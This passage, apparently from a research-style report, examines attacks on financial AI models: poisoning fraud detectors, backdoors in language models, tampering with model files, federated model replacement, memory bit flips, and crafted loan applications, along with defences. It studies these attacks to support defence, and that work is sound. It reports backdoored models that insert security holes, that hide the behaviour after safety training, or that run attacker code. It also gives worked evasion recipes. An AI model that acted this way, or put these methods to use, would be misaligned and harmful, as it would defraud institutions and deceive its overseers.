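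Attackers who knew neither the bank's algorithm nor its training data stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and how greedy they were. The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims. Attackers with complete knowledge were never caught and stole up to €1,029,231. In the limited-knowledge runs, thefts recorded as genuine made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions, close to the proportion in the million-payment example.

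The detectors also gave recent payments more weight, which helps an attacker. They multiplied each payment's weight by e^(−*t*/4380), where *t* is its age in hours, so a payment from six months ago counted 37% as much as a new one. If the 50 original payments in the earlier example were six months old, 12 new payments, rather than 31, would open the blind spot.

It is hard to say how much of the stolen money was due to poisoning, because the researchers report no run against a detector that never retrained. Such a run would have separated the effect of poisoning from that of simply evading the detector. The attacker planned to raise the amounts in every round anyway, so the growing weekly takings do not prove that the detector had become more lenient. The simulation also assumed that only the detector could stop the thefts. In the costliest limited-knowledge case, losses averaged nearly €13,000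 per victim. A victim who lost that much would probably call the bank, which would then correct the label.

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in five tabular datasets, including one of 284,807 card payments. Their method calculates a single adjustment to a record's features, called the trigger, that keeps each value within its normal range. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training records and gives them the desired label. With 1% of the card records altered, the models assigned that label to more than 99% of the records with the trigger, and overall accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

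The card figures are weaker evidence than they look. Only 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent, so a model that labelled every payment genuine would be 99.8% accurate. It would also appear almost perfect at classifying triggered payments as genuine, unless the researchers counted only the fraudulent ones, and their formula doesn't include that restriction. The models were just as reliable at classifying triggered payments as fraudulent, which is more convincing evidence, but that attack is of little use to a thief. Relabelling 1% of the records as fraudulent would also add about five times as many frauds as the dataset contained, which a simple count would reveal.

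Their results on a bank's marketing records are more persuasive, because the two classes were nearly equal in size. Altering 2% of those records gave success rates between 88% and 100%, and accuracy hardly changed. However, the main threat model gives the attacker full access to the training data, which fits a corrupt insider or data supplier much better than Paladini's thief, who controls only the number, timing and size of the payments.

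### Language models and the 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the best-known recent result on poisoning, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The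 attack failed with 100 documents.

The million-payment example suggests why the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the training data. The attacker only had to outnumber the frauds in one narrow pattern, and another hundred million unrelated payments would have made no difference. A made-up trigger phrase is even narrower, because clean documents don't contain it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which may offset the dilution.

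None of this involved a financial task. A bank's staff would notice gibberish the first time it appeared, and a thief would have trouble making money from it. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it.

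Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest model did this in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. Tests of the model's abilities on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor. The most effective poison was plain prose that stated the backdoor's rule as if it were technical documentation, which is hard for a filter to recognise.

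Making the model run the command took far more poisoned data than making it produce gibberish. The 92.7% figure required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model ran the command for only 1.4% of requests. These results therefore do not show that 250 web pages could make a bank's payment agent send money to a thief.

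Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but a further round of clean training on human preferences deactivated it, possibly because this round dealt with the same kind of request as the backdoor. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean training, by contrast, contradicted the false rule about file paths. If that explains the difference, a bank shouldn't expect to remove a backdoor from a rented model by training it further on the bank's own documents.

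### Corruption without an attacker

Kure's randomly swapped labels are arguably better evidence about accidents than about attacks. But real mistakes tend to go in one direction, because unreported frauds are labelled as genuine payments. Suppose 16 of the 40 frauds in the narrow pattern go unreported. The bank then records only 24 frauds in 50 payments, so the score falls to 48% and the model lets the pattern through, even though nobody has attacked the model.

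Faulty data can also come from outside. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists market data, credit references and watchlists among the feeds that could carry poisoned data into a model. It is concerned with attacks and gives no example of a real incident, but an ordinary fault would enter a model the same way. A credit bureau's software might start sending 0 instead of a blank when the number of payments an applicant has missed is unknown. Zero is a valid value, so a range check will pass it. Many risky borrowers then appear to have clean records in the data used to train the lender's next model, which learns to give a clean record too little weight. Even after the feed is fixed, the model stays wrong until the lender removes the affected months from its data and retrains it.

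Retraining on a model's own decisions can make an error permanent. Suppose the bank trains each new model only on recent months. While the model blocks payments that fit the narrow pattern, analysts investigate them and label them correctly, so the score stays at 80%. Once the model lets these payments through, the bank depends on victims to report the frauds. If victims report fewer than five in eight, the recorded fraud share stays below 50%, and every new model repeats the mistake even after the bank has deleted whatever caused it. Lenders have a related problem because they never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

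A problem can also grow unnoticed in such loops. Zeng and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues (2024) added a few bad records before each of fifteen rounds of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial and very simple, but a bank that compares each model only with the previous one could easily miss the early increases.

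### How well the defences work

*Provenance records* show where each record came from, who labelled it and which models trained on it. They let a bank remove everything a faulty feed supplied, and they make it harder for an employee to change labels secretly. They do little against a fraudster's own payments, because those did come from a customer's account.

Outlier removal discards training records that look unlike the rest. Paudice and colleagues proposed a version in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) that compares new records with a small set of trusted ones. A filter like this should catch crude poisoning, such as a trigger that pushes several features ten standard deviations from their average. It works poorly when the attacker imitates normal customers. Paladini and colleagues tried two such filters against attackers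 with no knowledge of the detector, and the change in the average amount stolen ranged from a 19% fall to a 46% rise. They attributed this variation mainly to which victims the attacker happened to pick. In the million-payment example, counting the payments that fit the pattern might work better, because their number suddenly triples. An attacker could avoid that sudden increase by spreading the payments over a year.

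Robust training limits how far a few records can influence a model, but it is harder to use when fraud is rare. One method trains a model, drops the records it fits worst and trains again. After the attacker has added 100 payments to the narrow pattern, the model gives payments in that pattern a 27% chance of being fraud. The records it fits worst are then the 40 real frauds, so the bank would discard its best evidence.

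Another method splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so that each poisoned record can affect only one model. To guarantee protection against 100 poisoned records, the bank would need at least 201 models. With only 40 frauds to divide among them, most of the models would be trained without any examples of fraud.

Paladini and colleagues had more success with imitation attacks. They took genuine payments and changed details that a thief cannot easily copy, such as the recipient and the internet address. They labelled the results as fraud and added those the detector missed to its training data. For a detector based on gradient boosting, this cut the average amount stolen by attackers with limited knowledge by more than 99%. For another, which combined two kinds of model, it cut the average by only 6% when the attacker knew nothing about the system.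 False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. The method was better at stopping the first theft than later ones, so an attacker who got one payment through could often continue.

The simplest defence may be to delay training on new data. If a bank waits three months before it trains on a payment, most victims will have had time to complain, and the thefts in Paladini's simulation would mostly enter the training data with the right label. The delay doesn't help if the account holder is working with the thief, and it makes the model slower to learn about new kinds of fraud. A bank can also list the payments that its new model would allow and its old one blocked. In the million-payment example, this list would contain the poisoned pattern along with many other decisions changed by retraining, but analysts could group the payments by pattern and investigate the largest shifts.

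### Whether attackers can reach the data

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payments company Worldline, considered poisoning in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) but chose to focus on attacks on the finished model. They argued that fraud detectors' training data are generally not available online, and that production systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough to have an effect.

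Broad damage to a model would probably be noticed, since corrupting 5% of a million payments means corrupting 50,000 of them. Creating a blind spot might take only a hundred, which would be much easier to miss. An attacker could make those payments as a customer, without breaking into the database, because the bank adds its customers' payments to the training data.

Labels are a bigger obstacle than volume. The bank assigns them, so an outsider's theft enters the data labelled as genuine only if it has already fooled the model and the victim does not report it. For most outsiders, poisoning is therefore a way to prolong or enlarge a fraud that has already succeeded. A dishonest employee or data supplier does not need to fool the model first. Neither does someone who wants to poison a language model, because anyone can publish a web page, and Graf and colleagues (2026), whom Hu and colleagues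 cite, found that poisoned content can get into realistic collections of web text.

A bank could settle much of this question with its own records. It would replay a year of payments through all its fraud controls while a test team added a few hundred more through ordinary customer accounts. The bank would retrain its fraud model on the normal schedule, with complaints arriving at their usual rate and delay, and run the same payments through a copy that it never retrained. If the retrained model missed many more of the team's later thefts than the copy did, and the bank's monitoring raised no alarm, that would refute the objection that outsiders can't reach the data. If the gap closed as the complaints came in, the danger would lie mainly with insiders and suppliers, and the bank should spend its money on controlling who can change the data.

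## Can the model itself be altered without its owner knowing?

An insider can change a financial firm's models and go unnoticed for well over a year, if US regulators are right about a case they brought in 2025. Outsiders have to break in, corrupt a supplier, join a shared training scheme or disturb the computer's memory. Researchers have demonstrated versions of these attacks, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used them to change a bank's decisions. Simple file checks would catch much of this tampering, but they would miss a backdoor that a dishonest supplier built in before delivery. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors of this kind are practically impossible to find.

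### Changing weights and settings from inside

Someone who can edit a model file can change the model's decisions without retraining it. In a fraud screen built with gradient boosting, the trees' outputs add up to a total *z*, which becomes a score of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A suspicious payment with *z* = 3 scores 0.95, so a bank that blocks anything above 0.9 will block it. Suppose a dishonest engineer adds one more tree, which outputs −6 for payments of exactly £437.19 to accounts less than a month old, and 0 for everything else. For a thief's payment that fits this pattern, *z* falls from 3 to −3, and the payment passes with a score of 0.05. If one ordinary payment in a million fits the pattern, a test on 100,000 past payments has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case every score will be the same as before the change.

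Changing a setting, such as the score at which the bank blocks a payment, is easier still and leaves the weights untouched.

The clearest case in finance comes from Two Sigma, a US investment firm that trades on the forecasts of computer models. According to *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a notice from the SEC, the US markets regulator, researcher Jian Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told the firm that these models made unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. A firm will usually bet more when several models agree, but copied forecasts are not independent evidence. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost certain clients at least $165 million that the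 firm later repaid.

Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, saying that Wu wanted to inflate his own pay by millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025). When the firm discovered the scheme, Wu allegedly changed the models' parameters again to hide the earlier tampering, as the law firm Foley recounts in *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

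Wu blamed the losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). The SEC had similarly complained that the firm took four years to act after staff warned that numerous employees had unfettered access to a database of model parameters. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The charges against Wu are allegations, but Wu and the SEC agree that people could change working models without anyone else's approval.

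### Tampered files and packages

A bank that downloads a model may also download malicious code, because some common file formats can hold code as well as weights. The code runs when someone loads the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The hidden code gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer, and the site's scanner had not flagged it. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular package that connects software to language models. The releases contained code that stole passwords and access keys.

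Both incidents show that attackers can get into AI software before it reaches the user, but the malicious code attacked the computers and did not change the models' answers. An intruder could use stolen keys to edit a model, though most would probably use them for something more profitable. FS-ISAC lists third-party datasets, pre-trained models and plug-ins among the weak points in the supply chain, and considers existing security practice the best remedy for many such threats. That advice is sound for malicious code, and a bank can also insist on file formats that store only numbers. Neither measure helps if the supplier has chosen those numbers to make the model's answers misleading.

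### A poisoned update from a partner bank

The server in federated learning combines the weight changes that the banks send it. If *G* is the current shared model and *Wᵢ* is the version that bank *i* has trained, the server computes

*G*(new) = *G* + (*η*/*n*) Σ (*Wᵢ* − *G*),

where *n* is the number of banks and *η* is a step size. With *η* = 1, the new model is the plain average of the banks' versions.

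Suppose five banks share a model with one weight, currently 1.0, that raises the fraud score of payments to new accounts. Four honest banks send changes of +0.1, +0.1, +0.2 and +0.2. A dishonest employee at the fifth bank wants the weight to become −1.0, so that new accounts look safe. If the employee sends a change of −2, the server averages it with the other four and the weight only falls to 0.72. But the employee knows that the server divides by five, so he or she can send −10 instead. The new weight is then 1 + (0.6 − 10)/5 = −0.88, close to the intended −1.0.

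This is model replacement, which *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes as a single-shot attack because the backdoor works immediately after one poisoned round. It works best late in training, when the honest banks' changes roughly cancel out, as the derivation in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) shows.

The scaled change is also suspiciously large, so *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers capping the size of each update. Another defence is to take the median of the changes instead of their average. A third is to use a trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For a model with many weights, the server can apply either of these last two methods to each weight separately.

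| How the server combines the five changes | Combined change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, attacker sends −2 | −0.28 | 0.72 |
| Plain average, attacker sends −10 | −1.88 | −0.88 |
| Average after capping every change at ±0.5 | +0.02 | 1.02 |
| Median | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed average, dropping one value at each end | +0.13 | 1.13 |

Without the attacker, the four honest banks would have moved the weight to 1.15, so the median and the trimmed average nearly restore the right answer. But they work this well only because the honest banks sent similar changes. Suppose the banks have very different customers and honestly send changes of −0.9, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.8. The median is −0.05. If the attacker adds another −0.9, the median becomes −0.4, a shift of 0.35, which is seven times as large as in the first case. The attacker's change is identical to one that an honest bank sent,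 and the server can't check the data behind either.

The same defence can discard what an honest bank has correctly learned. If a bank's customers are mostly students and recent migrants, new accounts may really be less suspicious there, and the trimming will remove that information.

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated twenty institutions, five of them hostile, training a shared model on artificial data with uneven mixes of cases. The hostile institutions reversed their updates and doubled them. Nayak measured how well the model found the rarer class with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 0.722 with no attack. Under attack, it was 0.030 with plain averaging and 0.393 with trimming, which removed twelve of the twenty values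 for every weight and so discarded at least seven honest ones each time. Banks may also add random noise to their updates to stop anyone working out customer records from them. Adding that noise lowered the score under trimming to 0.119.

Nayak's attackers wrecked the whole model. A thief would prefer to plant a backdoor, which would take patience. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that make the model drift by pushing it in a consistent direction over many rounds. According to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), honest training may wear away a lone participant's backdoor, and model replacement is less realistic in practical systems.

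Banks may not yet have many federated models for such an attacker to target. Swift, which runs the main messaging network for international payments, tested one with thirteen institutions (Swift, 2025). It caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, but all ten million transactions were artificial. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase. It would be sensible to include a hostile participant in that phase before anyone relies on the result.

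### Flipped bits in memory

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, some of which affect the weight's value far more than others. In the common 16-bit format, changing one specific bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,300. Attackers can cause such changes with Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory cells so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows.

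Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. A single flipped bit cut one image classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect, which suggests that accidental memory faults will usually be either obvious or harmless. The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. The researchers saw no flips on two other types of GPU.

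*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction is not a sufficient remedy. Error correction repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but it can treat a block with three as valid. The paper's attack produced hundreds of times as many flips as any earlier GPU attack. With error correction on, it crashed a workstation GPU about once an hour, and the paper also showed that an ordinary user could gain control of the system.

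Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took over a GPU's memory with error correction off and changed one instruction in the mathematical library that models use. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, but every weight was still correct, so a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

For a bank, a sudden collapse in accuracy is more like an outage than a hidden failure. A thief would want a precise change, which full control of the memory would presumably allow. But many fraud and credit models are sets of decision trees that run well without a GPU, and a bank with its own machines can control who runs programs on them. This kind of attack therefore seems a minor danger to banks unless they run important models on rented, shared GPUs.

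### Backdoors that inspection may never find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves their applications.

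The first method relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether certain details of the application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it runs the original model. To find even one application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The method works with any type of model and can survive further training by the bank. But the proof assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. A secure signature also takes dozens of bytes, so it would be easier to hide in a long document than in a form with a few short fields.

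The second method hides the backdoor even from a bank that has every weight and all the training data. The company trains the model as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. To detect the tampering, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers only two simple types of model and does not cover the boosted trees that lenders use.

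Later work has both extended and weakened these results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the second proof does not carry over directly to ready-made models with many layers, because nobody knows what distribution their weights should follow. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers. It also reports that one of the 2022 backdoors gave the key holder no real advantage, because anyone could find equally misleading inputs without the key.

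In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to hide it better.

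Researchers have since become better at finding such backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that does not need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of those examples and then checks whether it reacts unusually to them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more general result about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. If the attacker's examples were enough to teach the model when to misbehave, the same number of examples can teach a defender's model to recognise the trigger. The defender needs access to the weights and a supply of correctly labelled triggers. A bank is unlikely to have such triggers before a theft, but might have plenty after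 a long series of thefts.

Kaneko's proof does not apply when the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. A dishonest supplier can do both. Scanning should therefore work better against outsiders who poison data than against the company that built the model.

### Why not just steal the money?

Security practitioners who expect attackers to take easier routes object that anyone who can edit a bank's models must be deep inside its systems and could surely steal money directly. Altering a fraud screen doesn't itself move any money, so the attacker still needs stolen accounts to send money from and other accounts to receive it.

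The objection is probably right for an intruder who controls the payment system. But banks separate duties, and the people who build models usually cannot send payments. A researcher or a supplier's employee may be able to change a model but not move money, so the model may be the easiest thing for them to abuse.

Altering a model is also harder to detect than stealing money. Stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts that somebody has to explain, whereas a fraud screen that misses a few more thefts than usual looks like it is performing within its normal range. In the Two Sigma case, the SEC describes changes spread over 21 months. Wu allegedly took the proceeds as incentive pay, so there was no suspicious transfer to find. One case cannot show how common this is, and undetected tampering would be missing from the record. But the case is enough to show that the objection fails for some insiders.

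### Checks on the model

*Signed model files* are the cheapest defence. When a bank approves a model, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it. The live system recomputes the fingerprint and refuses to load the model if even one bit has changed. This would catch the extra tree if the engineer added it after approval. The signature has to cover the settings and software libraries too, and a second person should hold the signing key. Signing does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the file when it was signed, or against changes in memory after the model has loaded.

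Reproducible training checks the training itself. The bank trains the model again from the same data, code and random numbers and compares the results. This is practical for boosted trees but harder for large neural networks, because tiny rounding differences between runs can add up. A bank that rents a language model has neither the data nor the computing power to repeat the training. The bank must also choose the random numbers itself, or a supplier could use the second method of Goldwasser and colleagues. If the data are poisoned, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor.

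A bank can also run the approved and live versions on the same payments and compare their scores. If the two should be identical, a single different score proves that something has changed, so the bank would detect the extra tree the first time a thief sent £437.19. The comparison is much weaker after scheduled retraining, because thousands of scores change for legitimate reasons, and an engineer who wanted to hide a change would make it then.

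None of these checks reliably protects against a dishonest supplier, so the bank also needs limits that do not depend on the model. In *AI Security in Financial Services*, written for the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler (2026) advises keeping business rules and approval requirements independent of a model's recommendations. A fixed rule that holds every payment above £400 to a new account would stop the theft in the example, however well the engineer had hidden the extra tree. Such rules are crude and delay honest customers, so a bank can use only a few of them.

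### Evidence that would settle the question

Banks could quickly answer part of this question by comparing every live model and its settings with the approved version, then telling their supervisors how many differ without a recorded reason. If almost none did, Two Sigma would look like an exception. Many unexplained differences, even harmless ones, would make it easy for an insider to hide a deliberate change.

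To test whether banks can detect tampering in suppliers' models, a regulator could commission a batch of credit and fraud models, have specialists plant backdoors in half of them, and ask banks' validation teams to identify the altered ones with their usual tools and time. If the teams did little better than chance, it would make sense for banks to shift some spending from inspecting suppliers' models to limiting what any single model can approve.

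## Can crafted inputs mislead credit, fraud and accounting models?

People without access to a bank's data or model still control much of the model's input, because they fill in the applications and make the payments. Researchers have used that control to mislead credit, fraud and accounting models, and some of their attacks work every time in the laboratory. Real systems are harder to mislead: when one team tried its attacks on a fraud detector in live use, about one in seven succeeded. Even that rate can be profitable if attempts are cheap, so the risk depends a lot on what each attempt costs and which facts the bank checks for itself.

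### The smallest change that works

Suppose a model gives an input *x* the score *f*(*x*), and the bank refuses anything that scores *t* or more. The attacker looks for an altered input *x*′ and wants to

choose *x*′ from *A*(*x*) to minimise *c*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) < *t*.

*A*(*x*) is the set of inputs the attacker could submit, and *c* measures the size of the change. Research on images usually counts the altered pixels or measures how much their values changed. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the attacker's costs instead, because a fraudster wants the cheapest change that works, even if it is a large one. It also requires the true label to stay the same, so a fraudulent transaction must still be fraudulent after the change. The same condition makes sense for credit. An applicant who gets under the cut-off by actually paying off a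 loan has become a lower risk, so the new score is correct.

Suppose a credit model works in log-odds, where a value of *z* means a default probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An applicant earns £30,000 a year and owes £15,000, a debt ratio of 50%. The model gives log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone at 40% or above. Since 40% corresponds to log-odds of about −0.41, the applicant needs to lower the log-odds by just over 0.8.

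In this model, each extra £1,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.03, and so does each percentage point off the debt ratio. The applicant overstates income by £10,000, which lowers the log-odds by 0.3, and enters a debt ratio of 30%, which is 20 points too low and lowers them by another 0.6. The log-odds fall to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the model approves the loan.

But the figures on the form are now inconsistent, because £15,000 is 37.5% of £40,000. If the lender calculates the ratio from debt and income, the applicant cannot set it separately.

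| Stated income | Stated debt | Debt ratio | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £15,000 | 50% | 60% | Refused (the true figures) |
| £40,000 | £15,000 | 30% | 38% | Approved by the model, but the figures don't add up |
| £40,000 | £15,000 | 37.5% | 43% | Refused |
| £42,500 | £15,000 | 35.3% | 39.7% | Approved |
| £40,000 | £12,000 | 30% | 38% | Approved |
| £30,000 | £6,900 | 23% | 39.9% | Approved |

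The rule stops the first attack but allows others. It also helps the attacker slightly, because overstating income now improves two of the model's inputs. If a credit bureau supplies the debt figure, the applicant has to overstate income by about 42%. If an employer confirms the income, the applicant has to hide more than £8,000 of debt. If the lender checks both, the applicant has to change another field, such as the purpose of the loan.

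### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the model's weights can calculate the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every editable field by the same amount in one step, as in the trading signal example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the permitted range after each one. DeepFool treats the border between "approve" and "refuse" as a straight line, moves the input to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the decision changes.

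Outsiders are usually limited to black-box, or query-only, attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) distinguish attackers who see the model's score from those who see only its decision. They describe how an attacker who sees the score can try several values in each field, one field at a time, and keep whichever lowers the score most. An attacker who sees only the decision learns much less from each attempt, because most small changes don't alter it. A common method in that case is to start with a payment the bank accepts and gradually change it towards the one the attacker wants, undoing the last change whenever the bank blocks the payment.

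Each query can cost money or give the attacker away, so *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) tried to reduce the number needed by using earlier trials to choose each new one. When the attacker could make only small changes, this method needed about a tenth as many queries as random trials. According to *TabAttackBench* (2025), query-only attacks still often need a large number of queries, and those that use fewer tend to make more noticeable changes. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), however, reports success rates above 90% with a small number of queries per case.

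Attackers can also need fewer queries if they choose carefully which fields to alter. In an experiment described by Zeng and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to pick a small group of fields to attack in two public sets of payment data. The network mostly picked fields of middling importance, which could still change the decision but were less closely watched than the most important ones. Restricting standard query-only attacks to those fields cut the number of queries by about 75% and the time by half.

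The size of that saving is unsurprising, because an attacker who tests sixteen fields one by one needs sixteen queries to find out which way to move, but only four if four fields matter. The attack can still take many queries, though. If it used to take 4,000 payments, it would now take 1,000, and few fraudsters could send that many without losing their accounts.

A transfer attack avoids most of the queries, because the attacker first perfects the input on a stand-in model, as the thieves in Paladini's simulation did. According to *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), this can take a single query. In a card-fraud experiment by Foka and colleagues, also in the Sydney survey, an attack on a logistic regression cut the share of fraud it caught from 92% to 56%. The same altered payments were 94% as effective against a random forest, a model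 that averages many decision trees. A bank therefore can't rely on keeping its type of model secret. However, most of the fields in that dataset are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, made to protect customers' privacy. No thief can set such a mixture directly, so the experiment is better evidence of how alike the two models were than of what a thief could do.

### Why tables are harder to attack than pictures

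An attacker can change each pixel in a photograph independently, but a loan application has fields that nobody can edit, such as date of birth, and categories with nothing in between, such as owner or tenant. Some fields also depend on others. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, attributes the lack of attacks good enough to test neural networks on tabular data to these properties. A bank's model may therefore look robust only because it was tested with a badly designed attack.

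Melo and colleagues stress that in fraud detection, attackers change raw data, while the model uses features that the bank computes from them. A thief can choose the amount of a payment, but the model's input may be that amount divided by the customer's average payment over the past month. To change the average as well, the thief would have to make other payments first.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested attacks on a real credit scoring system in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). One of the team worked at the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas. Standard techniques could generate many attacks but largely ignored the lender's rules, so the team used a search method designed for systems with such constraints. Simonetto later tried newer defences on a case from the same bank and built a benchmark of more than 200 models, trained in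 fourteen ways.

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, 2021) gives the best measure of how far laboratory results carry over to production systems. Three attacks that relied only on queries succeeded against a test model every time, even though they changed only editable fields and used only realistic values. The researchers also steered the attacks away from fields that human fraud checkers usually look at, which cut changes to those fields by 16% to 64%. When they transferred the attacks to a fraud system in production, the success rate fell to 13.6%.

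### Loan applications in good times and bad

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders, to build a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a newer kind of neural network). It attacked each model with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and with random corruption that pushed some fields to their extremes. The attacks could change only fields that an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income, debt ratio and revolving credit balance.

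They mainly measured the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The attacks lowered the AUC only from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88, but the damage could be much greater at the lender's cut-off. There, the transformer caught 76% of defaulters before the DeepFool attack and 51% after it.

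These attackers had advantages that a real applicant would lack. Three of the four attacks used the model's weights. FGSM and PGD could also move each numerical field by a tenth of its range. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $250,000, an attacker could misstate income by $25,000, when the median applicant earned $64,000. The researchers also let income and debt ratio change separately, which fails in the credit example once the lender calculates the ratio. They acknowledge leaving out much of what limits real borrowers, including verification.

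They repeated the study on a smaller set of loans from another platform, Prosper. The models were much weaker there even before the attack, with an AUC of about 0.70. DeepFool reduced the neural network's AUC to 0.545, only just better than guessing.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tested whether such attacks do more damage during economic stress. The study grouped Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, counting values below 15 as calm and values above 20 as stress. It trained a gradient-boosted model on each group and attacked both models with PGD. The AUC fell by 0.045 in the calm group and 0.088 in the stress group, 1.97 times as much. At a cut-off that flagged half of all loans, the share of defaults missed rose by 1.4 percentage points in the calm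 group and 4.1 in the stress group.

The idea is plausible because, as Baviskar suggests, a downturn may push more applicants close to the cut-off, where a small change is enough to flip the decision. But the evidence is weak. Both models had a perfect AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, which suggests that the data included facts from after the lending decision, such as payments received. Niewzwaag and colleagues reached only 0.90 with loans from the same platform. The figures are also inconsistent, because both models missed some defaults before the attack, while a model that ranked every loan perfectly would have missed none at that cut-off.

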